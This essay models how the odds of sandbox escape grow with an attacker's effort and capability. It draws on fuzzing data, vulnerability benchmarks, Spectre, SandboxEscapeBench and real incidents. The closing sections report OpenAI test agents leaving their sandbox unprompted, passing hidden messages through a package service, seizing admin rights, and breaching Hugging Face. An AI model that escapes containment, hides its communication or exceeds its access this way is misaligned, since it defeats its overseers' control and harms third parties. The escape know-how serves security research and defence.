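Böhme and Falk explain the straight line by looking at one bug at a time. Plotted against the logarithm of effort, the chance of finding a single bug stays near zero, rises quickly around the effort at which we would expect to find it, and then stays near one. It goes from 10 to 90 per cent while effort grows about 22-fold. When there are bugs of many difficulties, these rises happen one after another and add up to a steady slope. In a simulation with 1,000 targets whose difficulties were spread evenly over 32 doublings, the total was close to a straight line. There is no such line with one target or with targets that are all equally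 hard.

The even spread over doublings is the same K/r pattern that Brady and colleagues needed to explain failures in large systems. The two results support each other somewhat, because one comes from mainframe bug records and the other from modern fuzzers.

This means a defender needs far more machines to find more bugs by brute force. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical ones. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. However, an attacker needs only one usable bug to escape a sandbox. If each tenfold increase in effort brings an average of one new usable bug, and the number found follows a Poisson distribution, a tenfold increase gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a hundredfold increase gives 86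 per cent.

### The same pattern in language models

Language models show a similar pattern when they attempt the same tasks repeatedly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied earlier data on models solving 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. The chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the share of problems still unsolved shrinks much more slowly, as a power law proportional to n^(−a) after n attempts.

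A heavy tail of very hard problems explains the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a appears if and only if the density of p, the chance of success in one attempt, behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. The gamma distribution has this form near zero, and the share of bugs still unfound under it falls as E^(−a) when E is large.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) briefly derives one direction. Here p is the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. After n attempts, almost all the problems with p well above 1/n have been solved, so most of those left have p around 1/n or lower. The share of problems in that range is proportional to n^(−a).

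After many attempts, only the hardest problems still affect the overall success rate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that distinguishing a problem with a 25 per cent success rate from one with 75 per cent gives almost no information about long-run success. It recommends making further attempts on the hardest problems.

This tail is hard to measure because, in 1,000 attempts, a success chance of one in a million usually looks the same as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by fitting a smooth distribution to all the success rates, including the group with no successes, but the estimate depends on the distribution they choose. Sandbox tests can't distinguish a bug that nobody has come close to finding from one that doesn't exist, so a curve that appears to level off may have reached its ceiling or only the hard part of the tail.

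The power law isn't universal either. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, and the failure rate of the attacks fell faster than any power law because there was no tail of very hard requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers produce the pattern partly by choosing problems with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that follow a neat law. Nobody designs a sandbox's bugs to vary widely in difficulty, so the evidence from operating systems and fuzzing is more relevant to them.

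### How steep is the curve?

Whether the chance of escape rises steeply depends on what we measure the rise against. In the gamma column of the table, the chance rises by nearly two percentage points an hour over the first ten hours, but by only about one point every 850 hours between 1,000 and 10,000 hours. The gain per hour therefore falls more than a thousandfold, while the gain per tenfold increase in effort falls only from about 15 points to 11.

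Both descriptions are correct, but they suit different decisions. The gain per hour is more useful to an owner who stops every program after 100 hours, while the gain per tenfold increase is more useful to one who expects attackers' budgets to grow tenfold every few years, because the chance of escape then keeps climbing at a fairly steady pace. Escape rates measured in tests of AI agents also rise roughly with the logarithm of effort.

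When effort is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the chance of escape can rise only so steeply. If an attacker finds a way out at a constant rate r, doubling its effort from E to 2E raises the chance of escape by exp(−rE) − exp(−2rE). This gain is at most a quarter, reached when exp(−rE) is one half. Several bugs with constant rates act together like one bug with a higher rate, so the same limit applies to them. If the rates are unknown, the expected gain is an average over the possible rates, and an average can't exceed its largest value. Doubling the effort therefore adds at most 25 percentage points, however many bugs there are and however their difficulties vary. For a tenfold increase the limit is about 70 points. A wide spread of difficulties keeps the actual gains well below these limits.

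### Attackers who do not search at random

All of this assumes that the attacker samples at random and learns nothing from its failures. The 25-point limit doesn't apply to an attacker that reads the code, forms a theory of where the flaw might be and doesn't repeat failed ideas. In the earlier example of 100 passwords tried without repeats, going from 50 guesses to 100 raises the chance of success from 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

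Security researchers raised a similar objection when Böhme and Falk asked for comments on their results. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, because better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format reaches more code with a fraction of the computing power. Böhme and Falk agreed that the way to deal with diminishing returns is to make the fuzzer smarter.

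Still, the straight line appeared even though their own fuzzers were not purely random. LibFuzzer and AFL keep any input that reaches new code and build on it. In a preliminary experiment, 32 such fuzzers that shared their discoveries covered far more code than 32 that didn't, but each new piece of code still required exponentially more machines. Guidance made the line steeper but didn't bend it upwards. This evidence covers only one modest kind of guidance, so it doesn't show how well an attacker that understands the program would do.

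The effect of a smarter attacker depends on which bugs become easier to find. If the attacker finds every bug ten times as fast, the curve keeps its shape on the logarithmic axis and shifts left by a factor of ten. If instead it finds the hard bugs almost as fast as the easy ones, the spread of difficulties narrows and the long tail disappears. The tail therefore depends on both the sandbox and the kind of search, so a defender can't measure it once for all attackers.

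This matters most for the bound N/(eE), which assumes that attackers and testers search alike. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how the bound changes when use differs from testing. His example is a small program with a main section and two branches, all of the same length. If testers send 99 per cent of their inputs down one branch and later users split theirs equally between the two, the bound on the failure rate becomes about 17 times as high. By the same formula, an attacker who used only the rarely tested branch would make it about 34 times as high.

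If the testers had divided their inputs equally between the two branches, neither change would have raised the bound. But Bishop doubts that anyone could balance the tests of a whole program this way, because of loops, shared routines and decisions that depend on one another. Anderson describes how software can therefore seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, and the next tester can then quickly find several bugs.

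## Is a smarter attacker the same as one who searches longer?

How much an attacker gains from being smarter depends on which bugs it gets better at finding. It might find every bug faster, find mainly the hard ones faster, or find bugs that a weaker attacker never would. In the first two cases, a weaker attacker can be just as dangerous if it searches for long enough. In the third, it can't catch up however long it searches.

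### A faster search for every bug

In the simplest case, capability multiplies every rate by the same factor. If a baseline attacker finds a particular bug at rate r, an attacker of capability c finds it at rate

r(c) = s(c) × r

where s(c) is the speed-up. Rates and effort enter the escape formulas only as a product, so the smarter attacker's chance of escape after effort E is the baseline attacker's chance after s(c) × E. In the earlier example with gamma rates, the baseline attacker had a 47 per cent chance of escape after 100 hours and 67 per cent after 1,000. An attacker who is ten times as fast reaches 67 per cent in 100 hours, and so do ten baseline attackers who search independently for 100 hours each.

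Compute imitates this kind of intelligence perfectly, and the ceiling is the same for both attackers.

### A larger gain on the hard bugs

Extra skill usually helps little with easy problems and a lot with hard ones. Exam designers describe this with a logistic curve, which relates a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. For bugs, we can put capability c and difficulty d on the same scale and write

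r(c, d) = R / (1 + exp(−(c − d)))

where R is the fastest rate at which anyone finds a bug. The rate is half of R when c equals d. If a bug is far too hard for the attacker, each extra point of capability multiplies the rate by almost e, or 2.7. If it is far too easy, extra capability changes almost nothing.

Suppose R is 10 per cent an hour, and a sandbox has one easy bug (d = 0) and one hard bug (d = 7).

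| | Rate for an attacker with c = 0 | Rate for an attacker with c = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 5% an hour | 10% an hour |
| Hard bug | 0.009% an hour | 5% an hour |

The stronger attacker finds the easy bug twice as fast and the hard one about 550 times as fast. It has a 50% chance of finding the hard bug within 14 hours, while the weaker attacker needs about 7,600 hours for the same chance.

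More compute can still make up for lower intelligence, but the amount needed now depends on the bug. A weaker attacker with twice the effort keeps up on the easy bug but falls far behind on the hard one. To keep up on every bug, an attacker that is g points behind needs at most exp(g) times the effort, which is about 1,100 times for a gap of seven points and nearly 500 million times for a gap of twenty. The ceiling doesn't change, but a weak attacker may be unable to reach it in practice.

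### Bugs that a weaker attacker never finds

In the last case, each bug has a threshold k, and its discovery rate is zero for any attacker whose capability is below k. Let m(c) be the mean number of usable bugs with thresholds no higher than c. With the Poisson assumption from before,

P(E, c) = 1 − exp(−m(c) × F(E))

and the ceiling is 1 − exp(−m(c)), which now rises with capability. If a sandbox has 0.5 usable bugs on average for a weak attacker and 2 for a strong one, the ceilings are 39 and 86 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent an hour for each bug, the strong attacker passes 39 per cent after about 29 hours. The weak attacker never passes it, so compute can't imitate this kind of intelligence at all.

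An attacker's rate of finding a flaw can be exactly zero even if it sometimes triggers the flaw, because it also has to notice what it triggered. Random inputs have some tiny chance of triggering almost any flaw, but a fuzzer that detects only crashes could trigger a silent data leak a million times without recording it, and running the same fuzzer on more machines wouldn't help. Rates of zero are therefore most likely for kinds of flaw that the attacker doesn't know to look for.

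### Seven models search the Windows kernel

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models the same budget to search the same code. Their benchmark, DeepBinary, covers 12 parts of the Windows kernel, with about 90,000 functions in total. Six handle file systems and storage, three serve requests from local programs, and three process network traffic. Microsoft distributes this code only in compiled form, so the models couldn't read the source.

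In each campaign, one model searched one target. It had a disassembler (a tool that turns machine code back into a readable form), a debugger and two virtual machines without internet access, but no hints about where the bugs might be. It could write up to 3 million tokens, including its reasoning. A bug counted only if it crashed the kernel when an ordinary user ran a program or attached a disk image.

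An automated judge replayed every crash on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. GPT-6 Sol then checked whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether the bug repeated an earlier one. GPT-6 Sol was also the most successful searcher, so it was judging some of its own findings. However, it rejected all 30 false explanations in tests with known answers, and Claude Opus 5 reached almost identical verdicts.

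The comparison used 84 campaigns, and another 120 tested GPT-6 Sol with different tools. The 204 campaigns found 146 previously unknown bugs, all of which still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the models had searched. The next table covers only the 84 comparison campaigns. It counts a bug once for each model that found it and includes bugs that Microsoft fixed during those nine months.

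| Model | Bugs in first 2 million tokens | Bugs in last million | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | 116 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 56 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 25 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | 19 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | $92 |

At most 27 of these 248 finds could reflect a fix that was already public when the developers trained or released the model. Three programs that read disk images, a familiar source of bugs, accounted for 186 of the finds, and more than half of those were attempts to read past the end of a block of memory.

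Few of the 146 defects would give an attacker control of the machine. Kim and colleagues classed 21 as memory corruption that might allow this, 43 as possible data leaks and 82 as only crashes. One of the 12 targets, the Windows licensing driver, matters especially for escapes because even sandboxed programs can reach it. Of the seven models, only Sol found a bug there.

### What more tokens bought

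Grok found 18 new bugs in its first million tokens per campaign, 6 in the second million and 1 in the third. It still submitted 12 reports in each of the last two intervals, but 11 of the final 12 were invalid or duplicates. Sol found 51 new bugs in the first interval, 22 in the second and 43 in the third.

A uniform difference in speed doesn't explain the gap between Sol and Grok. If Grok were only slower, its curve would be a stretched copy of the start of Sol's. If Sol found its first 51 bugs at an even pace, it would have passed 18 after about 350,000 tokens. That would put Grok at roughly a third of Sol's speed, so it should have found about 50 bugs by the end, but it found 25. If Grok kept finding one new bug per million tokens, it would need about thirty times its original budget to match Sol's total, and its rate was still falling.

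Sol's own curve is also a problem for the simple models. If each bug has a constant rate of discovery, the expected number of new finds can only fall from one interval to the next, but Sol's finds rose from 22 to 43. If bugs turned up independently and at an unchanging pace, a split at least that lopsided would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. However, finds probably come in clusters, because an AI model that has worked out how one disk format is stored can use that knowledge to find several bugs in a row. Clusters make lopsided splits more likely, and Kim and colleagues ran each AI model only once on each target in this comparison.

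Other results suggest that the models learned during the search. Kimi found more bugs in its last million tokens than in its first two million. It typically took 931,000 tokens between first reading a faulty function and reporting the bug, while Sol, Opus, Grok and DeepSeek took between 127,000 and 228,000. When Sol used a different disassembler, Binary Ninja, it averaged 41 bugs in the first million tokens and about 46 in the second. An owner who watched only the first million tokens of such a search and expected diminishing returns after that would underestimate the danger.

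Tools made a large difference. Without the disassembler, Sol found 23 bugs in 2 million tokens per campaign, and half of its campaigns found none. With it, Sol averaged 46 bugs in half as many tokens. Capability therefore depends on both the model and its tools, and a defender who tests a model with poor tools will underestimate it.

### Reading the faulty function and missing the bug

Most of the weaker models read the relevant code but missed bugs in it. The 248 finds came from 154 functions, and each model inspected 47 to 89 per cent of them. GLM inspected 113 of these functions and reported bugs in 13, while Opus inspected 90 and reported bugs in 52. Across the campaigns, the number of functions a model inspected barely correlated with the number of bugs it found.

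In the comparison, 110 finds still worked on the newer version of Windows. For 77 of them, another model had already inspected the same function by the time the bug was reported, but never reported a bug there. In one case, all six other models read the function within their first 58,000 tokens, and GLM, which came second to last overall, found the bug after about 600,000 tokens.

GLM's success is hard to reconcile with ranking attackers on a single scale, and so is the small overlap between the models' finds. The 110 finds covered 70 different defects, and only 16 of those appeared in more than one model's reports. Sol missed at least 24 of the 70. An attacker who uses several models may therefore find much more than one who spends the whole budget on the best model.

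A miss doesn't show that a model couldn't find the bug, though. Ten more runs of Sol across all 12 targets, with various tools, found 76 defects that no model had found in the comparison, and 58 of those appeared in only one run. A long tail of hard bugs would produce this pattern, and more compute does help find bugs of that kind. There were also many left to find, since the seven models had found only 58 of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in the tested code between January and September 2026.

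DeepBinary fits the logistic model best. The stronger models found many more bugs in code that the weaker ones had also read, and most of the bugs were of well-known kinds. But nobody has tested how much more compute would help the weaker models catch up. DeepSeek cost about a twentieth as much as Sol, so an attacker could run it from scratch about twenty times on every target for the same money. Those runs might find as many bugs as Sol, or they might keep finding the same 19.

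The study could not have revealed much about bugs of a new kind, because it counted only crashes.

### Flaws in designs once thought sound

The argument that an attacker who understands more can use more bugs is based on flaws that nobody had thought of as flaws. The clearest example is Spectre, a family of attacks on processors made public in January 2018.

A fast processor doesn't wait for slow memory when it reaches a decision in a program. It guesses the outcome and runs ahead, and if the guess was wrong it throws the results away. Because the processor undoes its mistakes, engineers had assumed that they had no effect on security, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, point out. They showed how to exploit a piece of code that checks whether a position lies inside a list before reading from it:

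1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies a position far outside the list, where a secret is stored, and makes sure that the processor has to fetch the list's length from slow memory.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads a byte of the secret and uses its value to choose which part of a second list to load.
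4. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results. But the part of the second list that it loaded stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each part of the second list. The fast one reveals the secret byte.

Kocher and colleagues used this method in JavaScript, the language of web pages, to read the memory of the browser running the code. A web page is supposed to be able to read only its own data, so this is an escape, though it only reads data and doesn't change any.

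Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google studied the Spectre attacks in Chrome and found that the processors were doing what their specifications required. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), they therefore call the vulnerabilities design flaws rather than processor bugs, and note that top minds had overlooked them for decades. A specification describes the values that a program can see, but many hidden states of the processor correspond to the same visible values. The time an operation takes can reveal which hidden state the processor is in, so a program that follows every rule of its language can still leak information.

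The software defences slowed programs down and didn't fully stop the attack. One made the processor pause at every branch, which more than halved the speed of a standard JavaScript test, and it blocked only one variant of the attack. Google eventually stopped relying on the language to keep websites apart and put them in separate processes.

Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips, which store data as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Repeatedly opening one row can drain charge from its neighbours until some of their bits flip. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) describes tests of 129 memory modules, 110 of which had the flaw. Every sandbox depends on the rules that reading memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the address written to, and these flips break both.

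In 2015, Google's Project Zero team used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client, a sandbox that inspects a program's instructions before running them. Their program passed the inspection and then flipped bits in its own code, which turned safe instructions into dangerous ones. Other researchers later used Rowhammer to attack one virtual machine from another. The same memory cells tend to flip each time, so an attacker who finds a useful one can then rely on it.

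Spectre supports the argument more strongly than Rowhammer does. Rowhammer was partly a new flaw, not just a new insight, because manufacturers had packed memory cells closer together. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Spectre's flaws had been in processors for decades, and a search for ordinary coding mistakes would never have uncovered them.

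A new idea of this kind also leads to similar finds. In September 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another attack in the Spectre family, which exploits how browsers and operating system kernels translate code while running it. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a related case in AMD's fifth-generation server processors. One of the three flaws was new, and AMD had to correct its earlier statement that these chips were not vulnerable to the other two.

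If m(c) grows without limit, the ceiling approaches 100 per cent and the first of the two opposed claims is right. But m(c) can keep growing and still have a limit. Suppose the weakest attackers can use 0.5 bugs on average. If each more capable generation adds another 0.5, the tenth can use five, and its ceiling is above 99 per cent. If each generation instead adds half as many as the one before, the total never reaches one and the ceiling stays below 63 per cent. Spectre and Rowhammer show that m has jumped in the past, but we can't infer from two jumps whether the additions will shrink.

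AI models have recently found long-hidden weaknesses of this kind in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in part of the encryption that internet traffic relies on. The companies said the flaws lie in the mathematics itself and have always been there.

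Experts can read a cipher's whole design, which they can't do with a browser or a processor, and they still missed these weaknesses. So a design's survival is evidence only about the attackers who have tried to break it. The companies did not publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were beyond human cryptographers or nobody had pursued them.

### Code built for people to understand

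Mozilla argues the opposite from its experience with its Firefox browser. *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the company searched Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Mozilla saw no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doesn't expect future models to uncover forms of vulnerability that humans can't understand. It says the code, though complex, isn't arbitrarily complex, because programmers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

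In the models, this means m(c) stops growing at about the level of the best human researchers. Beyond that level, a smarter attacker only finds the same bugs sooner.

The bugs in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) look like human mistakes. In one, which fuzzers had missed for years, a table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a counter too small to hold the number. In another, which was 20 years old, the browser moved a table of data while another part of the program was still using the old copy. A third required a careful combination of edge cases in distant parts of the browser. An expert can follow all three once somebody explains them.

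Figures from the security company Securin are consistent with this. In its *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, memory corruption, one of the oldest kinds of vulnerability, accounts for 57.7 per cent of the weaknesses behind AI-discovered vulnerabilities, compared with 19 per cent of those behind all 2026 vulnerabilities.

Mozilla's argument has three weaknesses. The judgement that a human could have found a bug came after the model had found it, and a bug is much easier to understand than to discover. By that standard Spectre was also within human reach, since humans discovered it, yet for decades nobody had identified it as a flaw.

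The search also favoured familiar types of bug. Mozilla's system asked the model to build a test case to demonstrate each bug, and Mozilla rates many bugs as serious because a tool reports a known type of memory error. As in DeepBinary, a flaw with no recognisable symptom could easily go unrecorded. The high share of memory corruption in Securin's figures may partly reflect which bugs such systems can confirm.

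Finally, the argument covers only code that people built to be understood. A sandbox's trusted base also includes the processor, and Firefox runs on processors whose inner workings are trade secrets. Mcilroy and colleagues name this secrecy as an obstacle to finding the processors' leaks. The people who wrote the browser's modules could have reasoned correctly about that code and still been wrong about the processor.

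Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI does more of the development work, codebases may grow beyond human comprehension, and the complexity of bugs could then grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. Mozilla considers it essential to keep critical software understandable. If developers fail to do so, the level at which m(c) stops growing could rise with each new model that writes code.

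### What would tell the two apart

A direct test would be to freeze one version of a sandbox and let each new generation of models search it. If Mozilla is right, the number of new bugs should fall from one generation to the next and eventually reach zero. If the set of findable bugs grows with understanding, each generation should keep finding bugs in code that its predecessors searched thoroughly. Mozilla's search can't yet serve as this test, because its engineers keep changing the code and the company says it hasn't found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

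Stronger models might keep finding new bugs either because they can find bugs that weaker models never could or because they find very hard bugs faster. To help tell which, researchers could give an older model far more search time on code that contains only the bugs a newer one had found. Suppose there are ten such bugs and the older model finds none in 100,000 hours. If it is equally likely to find each bug, its chance of finding any particular one is almost certainly below 0.0003 per cent an hour, which means an average wait of at least 38 years. But a thousand copies could do that much searching in two weeks. Such a test cannot prove that the older model would never find the bugs, but it can show how much searching a weaker attacker would need to do.

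The test must also detect flaws that nobody expects. Researchers could put a secret outside the sandbox and count every method of reading it, as Marchand and colleagues did with a file on the host, instead of counting crashes. Experts could then check how many of the successful methods fit a known category of vulnerability. To avoid hindsight, other experts should first search the same code without seeing the answers. If the growth argument is right, some methods will fit no category, and these experts will miss them even with plenty of time.

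If Mozilla is right that bugs stay within human reach because code is designed for human readers, then bugs that humans can't find should be concentrated in AI-written programs that no reviewer can follow and in hardware that outsiders can't inspect. If such bugs are just as common in carefully modular code by human programmers, readability doesn't give the protection Mozilla thinks it does.

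## What have tests and real escapes shown?

To escape, an attacker needs a way out and the ability to find and use it. Controlled tests have mostly measured that ability, by putting AI models in sandboxes with a known hole. Real escapes and a very large search that OpenAI ran on its own systems are better evidence of how often a way out exists.

### Eighteen containers with a planted flaw

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. Each task is a container with one deliberate flaw of a documented kind. Eight tasks involve the software that runs containers and its settings, six involve the Linux kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. Each container runs inside a virtual machine that acts as the host, so a model that escapes the container still can't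 reach the real computer.

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a security professional would need. The easiest tasks would take under ten minutes, and the hardest would take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks separately and largely agreed. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Level | Tasks | Typical flaw | Success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 |
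|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | An obvious wrong setting, such as a shared host folder | About 100% |
| 2 | 3 | An excessive permission with a well-known use | About 100% |
| 3 | 7 | A known kernel or container bug, or a rarer permission | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | A complex known flaw that takes several steps to use | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | A known flaw that requires deep knowledge of the system | 0% |

Opus 4.5 must have succeeded in all 30 attempts at levels 1 and 2, because it succeeded in 44 of its 90 attempts overall (49 per cent), with 14 of those successes at level 3 and none above. GPT-5 did about as well. The 40 per cent success rate at level 3 is uncertain because there were so few attempts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 26 to 56 per cent.

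Smaller models often kept up with larger ones on the most direct misconfigurations but fell far behind when they had to adapt an exploit or carry out steps in the right order. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18 per cent of all attempts and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16 per cent. The wider gap on harder tasks is roughly what the logistic model of capability predicts, since extra skill makes the most difference on problems that are hard for the weaker attacker.

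GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. In 92 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using all its tokens, often after writing that the task was impossible. Opus 4.5 never did this. A low score can therefore result from stopping early, and a model that stops early in a test may be more dangerous when something makes it keep going.

### More tokens and better hints

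Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as it did with the number of machines in Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford to make a lot of them.

Marchand and colleagues warn that this smooth line is an average over very different flaws. In one task, where the container had permission to read files on the host, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens. The model seemed to need a certain amount of work before it could succeed. In another task, where the container could see the host's processes, successful attempts ranged from short to long.

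The difference matters when an attacker decides how to divide its tokens among attempts. Suppose a flaw always takes 500,000 tokens to exploit. Ten attempts of 100,000 tokens would all fail, but one attempt of a million would succeed. If the attacker instead had a constant chance of success per token, the two plans would be equally good. A tester who sees no escapes in attempts of 100,000 tokens therefore can't rule out a flaw that a slightly longer attempt would exploit every time, and Marchand and colleagues caution against doing so.

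They also repeated the tasks with a hint that named the flaw, to separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. Below 100,000 tokens, the hint sped up both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 greatly, which suggests that early on the models mainly struggled to find the flaw. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. One explanation is that by then GPT-5 had either found the flaw without the hint or couldn't exploit it even with the hint. Marchand and colleagues offer another, that the hint made GPT-5 skip some exploration that would have helped it later.

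Capability therefore includes at least finding a bug and exploiting it, and the chance of doing both is the chance of finding the bug multiplied by the chance of exploiting it once found. If a model finds a flaw half the time and can exploit it 80 per cent of the time, it escapes in 40 per cent of attempts, and telling it which flaw is present would raise this only to 80 per cent. Finding a flaw was also fairly easy here, because the models had to recognise which documented flaw was present rather than discover an unknown one.

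### When a model breaks its own sandbox

Within two months of publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had scored 56 per cent on what appears to be the same measure, which would be 10 tasks.

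Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had crashed its own sandbox. An attack on a kernel or container software can easily freeze the machine it runs on, and the model can then no longer issue commands. Crashes also accounted for 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4-Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. They typically happened about a tenth of the way through an attempt.

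As a result, average success on the harder tasks stopped rising with more tokens. This looks like a ceiling, but a different process produces it. Suppose that during an attempt the model escapes at a constant rate r and crashes the sandbox at a constant rate q. Whichever happens first ends the attempt, so even with unlimited tokens the chance of escape is

r / (r + q)

If escapes are four times as frequent as crashes, the chance of escaping in a single attempt levels off at 80 per cent, even though the sandbox certainly has a way out. Five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one escape to 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. This is how a model can solve every task at least once while failing about one attempt in six.

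Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in real use and end the attack. Whether it would depends on how the system's owner handles crashes. Many systems restart a crashed container automatically, which would give the attacker another attempt. An owner who treats every unexplained crash as an alarm would keep the chance of escape close to that of a single attempt.

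### Flaws that somebody put there

SandboxEscapeBench measures the chance of an escape given that a flaw exists, because the researchers put one in every container. The chance of escape from an actual sandbox is this figure multiplied by the chance that such a flaw is present. If one sandbox in ten had a level 3 flaw and the rest had none, a model with a 40 per cent success rate at that level would escape from 4 per cent of them.

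The benchmark also leaves out previously unknown bugs, escapes from virtual machines and leaks through hardware. The tested models had a simple set of tools and no web search, so a better-equipped attacker might do more. Marchand and colleagues say the results don't show how likely a defended system is to be compromised. But they chose the easiest flaws because developers often make these mistakes in hastily built tools, so the chance that such a tool contains one may be considerable.

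The researchers, who were specialists in sandbox escapes, also made some mistakes of this kind. They meant to leave exactly one hole in each container, but while developing the tasks they found four unintended ways out. Two used default login details on the virtual machine, and two used known kernel bugs other than the planted one. The researchers closed these holes after models had used them.

### A virtual machine under repeated attack

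An informal test on an ordinary computer came closer to measuring whether a way out exists. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. He had planted no flaws in it. The model escaped three times, and after each of the first two escapes he removed the flaws it had used.

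The first escape used recently disclosed bugs in the host's kernel. Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, then installed every available update. The model escaped again through public bugs whose fixes had not reached the people who package updates, or bugs that nobody had classified as security bugs. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, and the model found several zero-days.

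Following the usual advice to keep systems patched did not prevent the second escape. The owner had installed every available patch and was still exposed to flaws that anyone could read about. Even a public bug can therefore be latent if nobody has told the defender that it affects security.

The model worked by itself for hours, but it occasionally froze the computer, and Dinaburg had to restart the machine by hand. Without someone to restart it, the first crash could have ended the attempt, as in the benchmark. The three escapes came from one tester on one machine, so they don't give an escape rate, but they show that a widely used kind of virtual machine had exploitable flaws at three successive levels of patching.

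### OpenAI's package service

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. They left the sandbox to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to leave.

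According to OpenAI's later technical report, each agent ran in a container without direct internet access. To install software, the agent used Artifactory, a JFrog package service hosted by OpenAI, which fetched packages for the container. OpenAI chose this setup partly so that containers would not need to contact public sites directly. But the service had to accept requests from the containers and connect to systems outside them, and agents repeatedly used it to get out of the sandbox.

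In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in the package service. OpenAI had given them all the same login details, which let them store files there, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a vulnerability in the service. On 26 June, other agents used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the service.

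Their activity took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the functions it knew were vulnerable. The new version came online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached a public website through it by exploiting another previously unknown flaw.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of flaw they used or how many agents were searching, but two successes in one day suggest that the flaw wasn't very hard for this model to find. One of the agents then tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked it, so it went through the package service instead. If several layers trust the same service, an attacker can use it to get past all of them, so the number of layers alone is weak evidence of security. On 19 July,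 agents took over another machine through a publicly known bug in its Linux kernel.

After reaching the internet, agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to gain control of parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. These steps took place outside the sandbox, so they affected how much harm the escape did but not the chance that it happened.

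### Why the agents tried, and what they shared

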